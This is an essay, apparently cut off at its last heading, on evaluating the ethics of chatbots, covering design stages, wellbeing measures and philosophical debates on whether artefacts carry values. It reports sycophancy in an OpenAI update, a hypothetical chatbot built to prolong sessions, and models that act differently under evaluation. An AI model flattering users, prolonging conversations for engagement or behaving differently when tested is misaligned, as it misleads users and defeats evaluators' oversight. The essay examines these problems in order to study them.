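# Ethics in the design and purpose of conversational agents

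## What a conversational agent is and when its ethics can be evaluated

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a computer program that people write or speak to in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on large language models, programs that learn to write fluently from vast collections of text. About half of American adults use chatbots, and a quarter do so almost daily, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature.

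Scholars have never agreed on a definition of a conversational agent. Chaves and Gerosa (2020), in *How should my chatbot interact?*, found no coherent definition in the research they surveyed and had to search for studies under eleven names, from "chatterbots" to "dialogue systems". They covered only programs that converse in text, excluding robots and voice assistants. That distinction is harder to maintain now that people both type and talk to the same assistant.

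### Three kinds of chatbot

A task chatbot does one job or works in one field. For example, Bank of America's customers use Erica to check balances and find transactions. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, takes on almost any task. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, is meant to be a friend, partner or character. Of the 56 studies that Chaves and Gerosa analysed in 2020, 59% dealt with task chatbots. At that time, a "general-purpose" chatbot usually meant a program for open-ended chat.

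Whether a conversational agent counts as an assistant or a companion depends on the criterion used. *Digital Companionship* (2025) classifies ChatGPT as an assistant and Replika as a companion because their companies present them that way, though it notes that users blur the distinction. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the settings that serve it, since both kinds of agent increasingly run on the same underlying software.

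Legislators have defined chatbots by capability. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots that only do customer service, along with some video-game characters and smart speakers, but it could well cover a general-purpose assistant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's definition is slightly broader than New York's earlier one, which also refers to a chatbot retaining user history and sending unprompted messages.

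Conversational agents can also be sorted by use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports people's main reason for using chatbots and, for 237 who donated their chat histories, the share of sessions that were companionship. By this measure, the same product can be a companion to one person and a tool to another. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026) accordingly calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category".

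JCOTS goes further and finds the distinction between general-purpose and companion chatbots meaningless for policy, because it attributes the risks to their shared technology and to design features. However, one study it cites found that general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. The product's label is therefore somewhat informative, though an evaluator cannot use it to determine how a given person will use the chatbot.

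### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

Building a chatbot takes several stages, and people make choices at each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the stages overlap and that different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

To train a model, developers first gather an immense amount of text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some of the harmful material, and feed the rest to a neural network, a system of simple computing units with adjustable connections. The network predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with what came next and adjusts the connections. After weeks or months of training on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has no consistent manner of its own. Their choice of what text to include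 and what to filter out has lasting effects on the model. In a study that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, models answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture correctly and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, turns the base model into one that answers people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes its model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by earlier models. Someone has to decide what "ideal" means, for instance whether a reply to a sad message should offer advice, sympathy or a helpline number.

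Next, in preference training, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. How these signals are weighted matters as much as which ones are included. Suppose, to simplify, that an answer's score is 0.7 times its accuracy plus 0.3 times the user's approval. An accurate answer that the user dislikes scores 0.7, and a flattering falsehood scores 0.3. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the accurate answer scores 0.4 and the falsehood 0.6, so training favors flattery even though nobody told the model to flatter.

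Written instructions can shape a conversational agent through its training or through its system prompt. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and character that the company Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses that document to write practice conversations, write responses that fit the document, and rank possible responses, all of which can serve as training material for later models. A system prompt is text that the company, or a business using its model, places before each conversation. The model processes this text anew each time, so changes to it take effect without retraining.

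A personality emerges from all this whether or not anyone plans it. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic cannot avoid shaping Claude's personality, because "even inaction is a kind of action". OpenAI designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects, and that no single default could suit the 500 million people who then used the product every week. Chaves and Gerosa list a chatbot's identity among its design features, and report that a well-drawn persona can raise engagement but can also play on negative stereotypes.

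Users interact with a model inside a product. The product's makers decide what its memory keeps between conversations, what accent, pace and apparent sex its voice has, and what its interface rewards. JCOTS describes points for logging in every day, closing questions that keep a conversation going, and exit buttons that are hard to find.

### Four moments for evaluation

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an AI system into seven stages and proposes that independent assessors ideally examine the system after each one. For chatbots, these stages can be reduced to four: choosing the purpose, designing the system, deciding whether to release it, and monitoring its use. At each stage, developers know more about the system but have less room to change it. David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in *The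 Social Control of Technology* (1980).

When the makers choose a purpose, an evaluator can learn whom they mean to serve, what problem they want to solve, and whether a chatbot is likely to improve on how people do the task now. Kim and colleagues give their lowest grade to a team that has not considered current practice. The evaluator can only forecast effects on users, because there is no behaviour to observe yet. A company that trains its own model can still change every part of the plan, including whether to build the agent at all. A business that builds a customer-service bot on another firm's model has less freedom, because it inherits that firm's data and training.

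During design, insiders can examine the data, model answers, reward signals and draft principles, and try out unfinished versions. Outsiders seldom can, since most developers of leading systems disclose little about how they build them. Nearly everything can still change at this stage, though a new system prompt takes minutes to write and a new round of pre-training takes weeks or months. It is hard to know how the parts will act together. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to ChatGPT that drew more on user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. According to its early assessment, the combined changes may have tipped the model into sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when they are wrong.

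The decision on release is the first at which evaluators have a finished chatbot to test. OpenAI put that update through automated tests, hands-on trials by its own experts, safety checks and an experiment with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update. It could have withheld the update or sent it back for more training, and it later said that launching was the wrong decision. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a related "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in tests before release than in real conditions. The report is discussing capability, but OpenAI's experience suggests that tests can also mislead about how a chatbot behaves towards users.

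Once people are using a chatbot, evaluators can see what they use it for. After the episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Some repairs at this stage are quick. The company changed the system prompt on the Sunday after the release, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could not undo the conversations that had already taken place. A developer also cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download. Correction may also cause harm, since JCOTS lists grief and distress in users whose chatbot's persona changes after an update.

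Kim and colleagues say that problems are typically easier and cheaper to fix when assessors find them early. This is plausible for foreseeable faults. Their trials covered a tool for tagging documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and the researchers did not try to show that a better process causes better outcomes.

### What counts as doing users good

An evaluator who asks whether a chatbot benefits its users needs some account of wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers usually distinguish three theories, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant experience and little suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want, and many of them count only what people would still want if they were fully informed. Objective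 list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them.

Theories of well-being differ in how they judge whether a companion chatbot is good for a widower who talks to it every evening, enjoys it, and has stopped seeing his friends. A hedonist adds up the pleasant evenings and subtracts any misery the habit brings later. A desire theorist asks whether the widower wants to live like this, and perhaps whether he would still want to if he saw where it was leading. An objective list theorist counts the end of his friendships as a loss even if he doesn't miss his friends. Each theory has a familiar weakness. Hedonists must rate a contented illusion as highly as the real thing if it feels the same. Desire theorists must say how to treat wants that the product itself created, and objective list theorists must explain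 who draws up the list and why the widower should accept it.

Empirical researchers work with questionnaires. Five of them recur in studies of chatbots.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Sample item or content | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How lonely a person feels | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" | 20 to 80 in the full version of 20 items; higher is lonelier |
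| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | Good mood, energy and interest over the past two weeks | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 0 to 100; higher is better |
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Symptoms of depression over the past two weeks | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | 0 to 27; higher is worse |
| GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) | Symptoms of anxiety over the past two weeks | "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" | 0 to 21; higher is worse |
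| Lubben Social Network Scale | Ties to family and friends | How many relatives or friends the person hears from monthly, can confide in and can call on for help | 0 to 30 in the six-item version; higher means more ties |

The WHO-5 comes closest to measuring what a hedonist cares about. The Lubben scale fits an objective list theory better because it counts social ties regardless of how the person feels about them. None of the five scales measures whether people are getting what they want. A high score on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 is a reason for a clinical assessment, not a diagnosis. Results can also differ between scales. For example, the widower might report less loneliness on the UCLA scale while his Lubben score falls.

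### The questions in dispute

People who write about the ethics of conversational agents disagree about whether anyone can assess a chatbot's ethics apart from its design, how its makers should specify its purpose before they build it, and how design choices affect users' wellbeing and the way people and machines interact.

Some evaluators hold that a chatbot's behaviour alone is enough to judge it. Others hold that the design itself carries values. They include practitioners of value sensitive design, a method for turning the values of affected people into design requirements. A third view is that makers must settle a chatbot's purpose before they build it. This view goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum's alarm at how people took to ELIZA, his 1966 chatbot. Defenders of general-purpose assistants disagree, arguing that nobody can foresee all the uses of such a product and that developers should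 release it with care and correct it as they learn. A fifth view is that evaluators should judge the relationship that forms between user and chatbot.

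## The view that a chatbot can be judged by its behaviour alone

People who say that an evaluator can judge a chatbot "apart from its design" may mean one of three things. Some mean that the evaluator does not need to know how the makers built it. Some mean that the design should not affect the verdict, even when the evaluator knows it. Others mean only that the evaluator should wait until the chatbot is finished. These claims are easy to confuse, and good arguments for the first often fail to establish the second.

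Suppose an inspector tests a debt-advice chatbot through its public website and finds its answers sound. A former employee later sends her training records showing that the makers rewarded answers that steered people towards one lender. The inspector may have believed only that she could do her job without such records, as a jury can convict someone without knowing the motive and still think that motives matter. In that case, she can now revise her verdict. If she believed instead that design should not count, the records give her no reason to revise it, though they may suggest further questions to put to the chatbot.

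Whether to judge a chatbot by its behaviour alone is a separate question from when to judge it. An assessor can examine a finished chatbot along with all its design documents, and a developer can judge an early prototype purely by its answers.

### Why conduct might be enough

Chatbots that work in very different ways can behave alike. Ruane and Nallur (2020), in *EHLO WORLD*, describe chatbots that follow hand-written rules (if the user wants X, reply with Y) and others that generate replies after training on data. Either kind serves a customer equally well if it answers a question about a refund honestly. Ruane and Nallur therefore want an "implementation-agnostic" standard, comparable to a hardware standard, that would require every company to make its chatbot meet a minimum level of behaviour, however it works inside.

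Outside examiners often have little evidence besides a chatbot's behaviour. Companies guard their training data as trade secrets, and data protection law may stop them from sharing it even if they want to. Most people also could not check an explanation of every decision a system makes.

Intentions are also hard to infer from a product. If a chatbot ends a reply by asking whether the user wants to keep talking, the company behind it may want to comfort people or to show them advertisements. Users can also suffer from behaviour that nobody intended, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

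Finally, users choose what to do with a chatbot. The same assistant can help one person write a letter of condolence and another write a fraudulent email, and it seems odd to credit or blame the design for both.

This last argument is weaker for chatbots than for most tools, because people often don't know what a chatbot is for. Ruane and Nallur point out that shoppers expect a human salesperson on commission to push a sale, but may take a recommendation chatbot's information as largely unbiased. If shoppers don't know that the chatbot's owner built it to sell, they have not chosen to use it as a sales device.

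Ruane and Nallur also give an example that challenges the claim that design should not count. Some travel websites tell visitors how many other people are looking at the same room, and users found that a random-number function in the page's code generated the number. Whether "Nine people are looking at this" is an honest report or a fabrication depends on whether the software counted nine people or drew the number at random, but the visitor reads the same words either way. A defender of the behavioural view can answer that the number was false, and that an evaluator could have caught this by refreshing the page and watching the number jump. That answer works here because the deception was crude. If the site's owners had made the invented number drift slowly up and down, an evaluator would have needed either the true visitor count or the code to detect the deception.

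### Pitt's value-neutrality thesis

The best-known philosophical support for judging a chatbot without considering its design comes from Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), he defended the value-neutrality thesis that technological artefacts do not have or contain values. He defined a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (2024), Costa and Andrade reject his thesis but reconstruct three arguments for it.

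One argument is that if artefacts had values, each would have too many. An artefact results from many decisions, each reflecting somebody's values, so picking out one as its value is arbitrary. Users add more values, as with the football stadium at Pitt's university. The president values it for prestige and the players value it as a step towards a professional career, while others may think it has no place at a university. Similarly, admirers of the F-16 fighter jet may care about its speed or its looks and hate war. A chatbot seems to fit this argument well, since its makers reward accuracy, safety and user approval at once.

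Pitt's second argument is that nobody can find a value in an artefact by observation. His example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered so that buses could not carry poor and black New Yorkers to the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt is willing to grant it. He asks his opponents to point to the racism on the engineering drawing. They can point to the bridge's height, but that is only one of many numbers on the drawing. On the road itself, Pitt sees only bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He argues that if Moses was a racist, the racism was in his mind. Somebody who looked for values in a language model's file in the same way would find billions of numbers, with no label identifying a trait such as flattery.

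Pitt's remaining argument is that his opponents, who attribute values to machines, are looking for something other than themselves to blame.

He accepts that technology carries values in a trivial sense, because people make it and all human decisions involve values. But he denies that we learn anything particular about technology from this.

Pitt's thesis that artefacts hold no values gives little support to the view that a chatbot can be judged by its behaviour alone. If it is true, "this chatbot is manipulative" must be shorthand for a judgement about people, including the chatbot's makers. To judge them fairly, an evaluator would want to know what they were trying to do, and would look for the answer in their design documents.

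### Replies to Pitt

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, distinguishes two premises in Pitt's argument about observation and denies both. The first is that an artefact has a value in it only if that value can be identified there, and the second is that no value can be identified there.

Miller rejects the requirement that values be identifiable, arguing that Pitt confuses whether a value exists with whether someone can detect it. Some designs work because people overlook them. For example, city benches with high bars between the seats keep homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never notice what the bars are for.

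Miller answers the claim that nobody can identify values by describing how people do it. They can read design documents. Those for a game that taught girls to program, for example, named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. They can also ask why a feature is there. Miller turns this into the principle that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if performing that function effectively requires certain physical features, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The bars on the bench meet this test fairly easily. A chatbot's exit button comes close if it is hard to find, since it is difficult to think of a good reason for hiding it. A follow-up question at the end of a reply does not, because it may simply help the user.

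Miller also argues that values in technology are not trivial, because artefacts last. In Winner's account, Moses's bridges kept excluding people long after segregation had lost its legal and political support. This applies only partly to chatbots, since a company can quickly change a system prompt or withdraw an update. The choice of training text lasts much longer, especially once other businesses have built products on the model.

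Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees that Pitt is wrong but thinks Miller has not shown why. The bench shows that a value can be hard to notice, but Pitt requires only that somebody be able to identify it. Heyndels asks who must be able to do so. A person who cannot program could not tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might. He also thinks Pitt could accept everything Miller says about documents and signs and still reply that the material itself is neutral, whatever people express with it.

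Heyndels traces Pitt's mistake to the assumption that an artefact is only a physical object. A description of a hammer's mass and shape leaves out the essential fact that people made it to do a job, which it can do badly. Researchers routinely find out about such functions. Biologists establish what hearts do, and historians argue from evidence about what Moses wanted from his bridges. Once researchers know what someone made an artefact to do and what people mostly do with it, they can assess both morally. Heyndels includes harmful functions that nobody intended, citing cameras that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's.

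This reply is more damaging because it does not require anyone to find a value in an object's materials. It also lets the evaluator use both the history of the design and the record of use, whereas someone who looks only at behaviour ignores the design history.

Costa and Andrade add that Pitt fails his own standard. He said that a definition of "value" must not rule out values in artefacts from the start, but then defined a value as a motivating state, which only people and perhaps some animals can have.

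The philosopher David Morrow makes a different argument, described in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He takes neutrality to mean that a technology has bad consequences only when its users have vicious preferences or act in ignorance. He objects that technology changes what people do by changing how much money, time or effort it takes. A faster train may persuade a woman who lives three hours from New York to see a Broadway show instead of a local one. Similarly, industrial fishing gear makes it easy to overfish, and streaming makes it easy to put off something more worthwhile, even for people with decent preferences. A companion chatbot might make an evening's conversation so easy that a lonely man stops ringing his friends. The IEET essay calls Morrow's argument plausible but questions whether users are always blameless, since a fisherman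 who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame.

Morrow's argument counts against neutrality but barely weakens the behavioural view of chatbots. He is concerned with the effect of having the technology around, which an evaluator can in principle study without knowing how it was built.

Pitt still has defenders. He restated his position in a short chapter in Robson and Tsou's *Technology Ethics* (2023), alongside an opposing chapter by Morrow. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) compare the two chapters in *The Ethics of Technology* and prefer Pitt's. They find that he separates technical features from moral values, while Morrow sometimes blurs them, and that Morrow's observations about behaviour do not prove that technologies have values of their own. They also prefer Pitt's account of responsibility, which holds responsible the users, societies and institutions that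 choose, deploy and regulate a technology. They worry that Morrow's focus on designers excuses everyone else.

Defenders of neutrality are right that a technology can change what people do without containing a value. Their point about responsibility helps Pitt less than they suppose, because the company that trains a leading chatbot usually also deploys it, so Pitt's own list of responsible parties includes the maker. Miller observes that neutrality can also provide excuses, since arms dealers use it to disclaim responsibility for what their weapons do. Heyndels rejects neutrality and still holds that only people are responsible.

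It is also uncertain how far these examples apply to chatbots. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) notes that critics of neutrality have mostly argued from technologies without AI, then argues against neutrality for artificial agents, whose models can include representations of moral values. "People kill people" is a less natural thing to say about a chatbot than about a gun, because a gun fires where its owner points it, while a chatbot writes sentences that neither its user nor its maker chose. Some people also argue that because AI is neutral, lawmakers should regulate its uses and not its design, an inference that OEB Insights' *On Good and Evil* (2023) calls mistaken.

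### Monitoring the dialogue from outside

Engineers can apply the behavioural view by leaving the chatbot as it is and attaching a separate program that checks what it writes. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype built for online customer service. It applies a company's code of ethics and conduct to replies, regardless of whether a chatbot or a human employee wrote them.

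The prototype divides the work among several small programs. One extracts the reply from the chat, and another translates it into a logical statement. A third applies ethical rules to the statement, and a fourth alerts the chatbot or employee to any violation. In the researchers' example, a customer asks about the features of ProductX and receives the reply that it is environmentally friendly. The system's stored knowledge classes this claim as a "sensitive slogan", and one of its rules is:

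unethical(V) if answer(V) and sensitiveSlogan(V) and not relevant(V)

Here "not relevant" means only that the system has no information that the slogan is relevant. Because it has none, it labels the reply unethical. If someone adds the fact that environmental friendliness is relevant to this product, the system no longer applies that label. When no existing rule covers a reply, a human expert labels it ethical or unethical, and a learning algorithm derives a rule from the case.

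Developers can test and update such a monitor without touching the chatbot, reuse it with other chatbots, and show which rule produced a verdict. Dyoub and colleagues suggest it could also check replies before they go out and block the bad ones. But they had tried the prototype on only a very small set of examples, and its translator could handle only simple sentences.

An evaluator who uses the monitor still has to consider questions about design. People decided that environmental claims are sensitive slogans and that a lack of information about relevance should count against the speaker. A customer who cares about pollution might think the reply about ProductX is a good answer. The company also supplies the code of conduct, so a reply that passes has met the company's standard, which may be low. Once a company lets the monitor block replies, the monitor is also part of the product, and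 its use is another design choice for the evaluator to examine.

Ruane and Nallur's common standard has a similar limit. They propose combining regulation, which would consist mostly of prohibitions, with checks by developers during development. One rule would forbid a chatbot from bullying a user into a decision, and a matching checklist would cap how many times it may respond to a refusal with another offer. An evaluator can test whether the chatbot stays within the cap by talking to it and counting the offers.

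Another of Ruane and Nallur's rules would forbid companies to store personal information that a customer reveals in conversation. Testers can't check this by talking to the chatbot, because it can give the same reply whether the company encrypts the customer's account number or leaves it in a log that a whole department can read. Ruane and Nallur would have testers search the stored logs and confirm that the developers built the software with a certified component. They begin by asking for a standard that ignores implementation, but these tests inspect the implementation. They also write that "we cannot separate the machine from the goals of the owner".

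### Two chatbots with identical answers

An invented example shows how much an evaluator can conclude from behaviour alone. Two companies each sell a meal-planning chatbot. One trained its chatbot, Linger, to lengthen sessions, and the other trained its chatbot, Finish, to help users finish their tasks. An evaluator asks both the same 200 questions and gets identical answers, word for word.

She can say whether those answers were accurate, polite and safe, and that the two chatbots did equally well. But she cannot say how the chatbots differ, because any score she calculates from their identical answers alone must be the same for both.

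*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem in general terms. A test covers a finite set of the conversations a chatbot could have. Two hypotheses about the chatbot may agree on every conversation in the test but disagree on some outside it, in which case no test result can show which is true. The argument assumes that such pairs of hypotheses exist, which is plausible for a system as complicated as a language model. The paper is about models that behave differently in response to signs of evaluation. Linger could pass its test without responding to such signs, because the evaluator asked single questions and a chatbot that prolongs sessions may only do so when the user tries to leave.

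How serious this is depends on where the two chatbots differ. Suppose that when a user says goodbye, Linger asks another question 30% of the time and Finish never does. If the evaluator adds ten goodbyes to her test, the probability that Linger asks nothing after any of them, and she misses the difference, is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. Suppose instead that the chatbots differ in only one conversation in a thousand, perhaps when a user mentions living alone. If she tests 200 conversations chosen at random, the probability that she misses the difference is 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 82%.

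An evaluator who knew that a company had rewarded its chatbot for long sessions would test how it responds to goodbyes and to lonely users, rather than choosing conversations at random. Knowing the design would help her choose these tests even if she thought that only behaviour should count in the end. With access to the training, she could also compare versions of one model that differ in a single goal, as researchers have done with warmth.

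The case is harder if Linger and Finish would give the same answers in every possible conversation. Users would then get the same service from both, and the claim that design should not count looks strong. Even Pitt's critics give little reason to condemn Linger itself. Miller's principle requires a feature that has no other reasonable justification, and Linger has no feature that Finish lacks. Heyndels would consider both what the company made Linger to do and how people use it. People plan their meals with it and leave, so it fails as a device for lengthening sessions.

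The evaluator could still criticise the company for what it tried to do, and Pitt would not object, since that is a judgement about people. The evaluator would also have a practical reason to prefer Finish if she were advising a hospital that planned to use one of the chatbots for five years. Both companies will update their chatbots in that time, and the one that rewarded long sessions will probably do so again.

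## The view that a chatbot's design carries values

Linger's makers wanted long sessions, but its users plan their meals and leave. Philosophers who reject Pitt's claim that artefacts hold no values disagree about whether such a product carries the value its makers had in mind. Some look at what the designers intended and achieved, and others at what the product makes easy or hard. Practitioners of value sensitive design spend less time on this dispute and try to establish which values a product ought to serve and turn them into requirements that engineers can check.

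### Intended, embodied and realised values

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, distinguishes three ways a value can be connected with a technology. An intended value is one the designers aimed for. A realised value is one the technology brings about in actual use. An embodied value is one that the designers intended and that the technology serves when people use it properly. More exactly, an artefact embodies a value if somebody designed it for that value and, as a result, its designed features can contribute to that value in suitable circumstances.

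A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to keep out floods and it does so. A badly made pacemaker does not embody wellbeing, however good its designers' intentions. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. By the same reasoning, Linger does not embody long sessions, because its makers intended them but failed to bring them about.

Van de Poel requires both conditions because he wants the value to belong to the artefact. Good intentions belong to the designers, and bad results may come from misuse or bad luck. One fatal crash, for instance, does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe. There is also a practical reason, which is that assessors would like to judge a product before people start using it, and nobody can observe its realised values until then.

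Suppose a company gives its assistant a memory of past conversations so that users need not repeat themselves. The intended value is convenience. The memory also embodies convenience if the assistant reliably remembers a woman's nut allergy when she asks for recipes, but not if it keeps forgetting. Now suppose the woman shares her account with her teenage son, and the assistant mentions to him a medical question she asked last week. The memory has realised a loss of privacy, but on van de Poel's account it does not embody that loss, because nobody at the company intended it.

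The distinction helps the company decide what to repair. If the memory works as planned and the trouble comes from a few people sharing accounts, the company can encourage them to set up separate profiles. If the memory is faulty, the company has to change the design. If many households share accounts, the company should add privacy to the values it designs for. Van de Poel holds that designers are obliged to redesign a product once harm occurs systematically. He would then say that the memory fails to embody privacy, but not that it embodies intrusion.

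### What a design makes easy or hard

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks van de Poel's account gives too much weight to designers' intentions. Intentions are hard to infer from a product, since a designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Even when intentions are well recorded, van de Poel must say that two identical objects can embody different values if a second manufacturer copies a product exactly but has different aims. This happens with chatbots whenever a business downloads a published model and offers it unchanged for its own purpose. Klenk also objects that people find new uses for products, and these uses cannot change what the original designers intended. Some people, for example, have used portable cassette players to listen to sermons.

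Klenk replaces intentions with affordances, a term that the psychologist James Gibson coined for what an environment offers an animal. A flat, firm surface at knee height affords sitting, so the same surface may afford sitting to an adult but not to a child. On Klenk's account, an artefact embodies a value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome or to oppose. An assault rifle has negative value because it makes killing easy, even if nobody ever fires it.

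A sufficiently determined person can use almost any object for almost any purpose. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer takes many years to kill his victim with a spoon. To avoid condemning objects for such far-fetched uses, he asks how many people gain the ability to do the act, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are.

An evaluator who applied this to the assistant's memory would start with what the memory lets people do. Users can easily resume yesterday's work, or confide in the assistant for months without explaining the background again. Anyone who picks up an unlocked phone can also easily find out about its owner by asking the assistant. Memory also makes it harder to move to a rival assistant, which would lack this information. The evaluator would count all of these effects, whether or not the company thought of them, and would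 give the unlocked phone considerable weight, since snooping takes no skill and families leave phones lying around.

### Behaviour that nobody planned

Much of a chatbot's behavior results from training rather than from instructions or features that someone designed. Its makers may discover this behavior only later, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

Van de Poel recognises that learning systems are a special case because an AI system can "disembody" a value by adapting until it no longer serves that value. He concludes that people must keep monitoring and redesigning such systems. But on his account, the update did not embody flattery, because OpenAI did not design it to flatter, and can only be described as failing to embody honesty. That description would also fit a chatbot that was merely often mistaken, so it does not distinguish flattery from error,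 which is a different fault and calls for a different repair.

Klenk can describe the fault more directly. The update made it easy to get approval for a bad plan and hard to get a frank opinion. An evaluator could establish this by talking to the chatbot, without asking what OpenAI had intended. His account is better for behaviour that a model learned but nobody planned.

Klenk's account of affordances fits chatbots imperfectly. He defines an affordance by what is likely to happen when a person tries to do something, but a user who asks for honest criticism and receives flattery was not trying to be misled. The harm comes more from what the chatbot does than from what it enables the user to do. To apply the account, an evaluator has to redescribe the flattery as an obstacle to what the user wanted. This difficulty reflects the account's origins in examples such as chairs, rifles and post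 boxes, which do nothing until somebody uses them.

Van de Poel's account is still more useful for deciding what OpenAI owed its users. It distinguishes a company that has overlooked a fault from one that knows about it and leaves it in place, whereas the affordances are the same in both cases. The two accounts are compatible, as Klenk himself accepts, and an evaluator could look for faults in the affordances and then consider the company's intentions when deciding how much it is to blame.

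Steinert (2024), in *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance*, raises a further objection to the focus on intentions, arguing that philosophers concentrate on the moment of design and neglect later maintenance. Maintenance can preserve a value or introduce one that the designers never had in mind. This applies well to chatbots, whose makers alter them every few months. A company that launched an assistant to help people and later added advertisements would have changed what the assistant is for without designing a new one. The objection is less fair to van de Poel, who treats redesign as continuous and counts users and operators among those who can carry it out.

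### The objection that nobody can insert a value

In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) reject both accounts. They take values to be what people regard as important and point out that people keep reinterpreting their values. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when it came to require doctors to obtain patients' informed consent to experiments. They argue that something so social and changeable cannot be contained in a string of ones and zeros.

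Johnson and Verdicchio base their alternative on two meanings of "AI". The term can mean a computational artefact, which is the code and the machine that runs it, or a sociotechnical system, which includes the people who build, use and pay for the artefact and the rules they follow. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that only the system can have a relationship to values, and that technology and society produce this relationship jointly.

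One of their examples is an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, written to be gender-neutral. A social network showed it to fewer women than men. The network auctioned each advertising slot, and advertisers of consumer goods were bidding heavily to reach young women, so showing them the job advertisement cost more. The bias arose from the auction software together with what advertisers would pay, even though no line of code favored men.

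Johnson and Verdicchio also discuss Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned to talk from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. Internet trolls organised to teach it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that one might call Tay racist, but only if "Tay" includes the people it learned from. They doubt that programmers could have fixed Tay by changing the code alone, because the programmers would also have needed to control whom it talked to and keep up with what a society finds unacceptable.

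Johnson and Verdicchio challenge van de Poel with the case of Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Suppose that it embodies the value of defending Israeli lives, and that Hamas then finds a tactic that gets missiles through, although the code has not changed. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value has left the system and, if so, whether Hamas removed it. They add that other people see the same system as a tool of domination. They also argue that Klenk is wrong to locate an affordance in a thing, because an affordance is a relation between the thing and its user. A focus on users also leaves out everyone else the technology affects, such as the women who never saw the job advertisement.

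Van de Poel has an answer to the Iron Dome case, because his definition requires only that an artefact can serve the value in suitable circumstances. A dike, for example, still embodies safety after an exceptional flood has flowed over it. He also describes AI systems as combinations of artefacts, people and rules, so their values are not confined to code, and a system can embody a value when only some of its parts were designed for it.

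Tay is also weaker evidence for the objection than it looks. Microsoft made a design choice when it let the chatbot learn from strangers in public. The racism came from society, but Tay would not have picked it up from its correspondents if it had not learned from them. Even when design and society both shape a chatbot's behaviour, it is possible to isolate what the design contributes. If a company offers two versions of a chatbot to similar people in the same week, and only one version flatters them, the difference between the versions explains the difference in behaviour. "Inserting" a value is a poor metaphor for this, but the design can still make a difference.

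The two sides have since moved closer. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, write that values guide what people do with technology and also arise from it. In their example, the fairness of software that looks for welfare fraud depends partly on the algorithm, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice and whether citizens can appeal. Likewise, a school might buy a tutoring chatbot designed with care for pupils' privacy, and then require pupils to hand in transcripts of their conversations. An assessor who inspected only the chatbot would miss that requirement.

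### Value sensitive design

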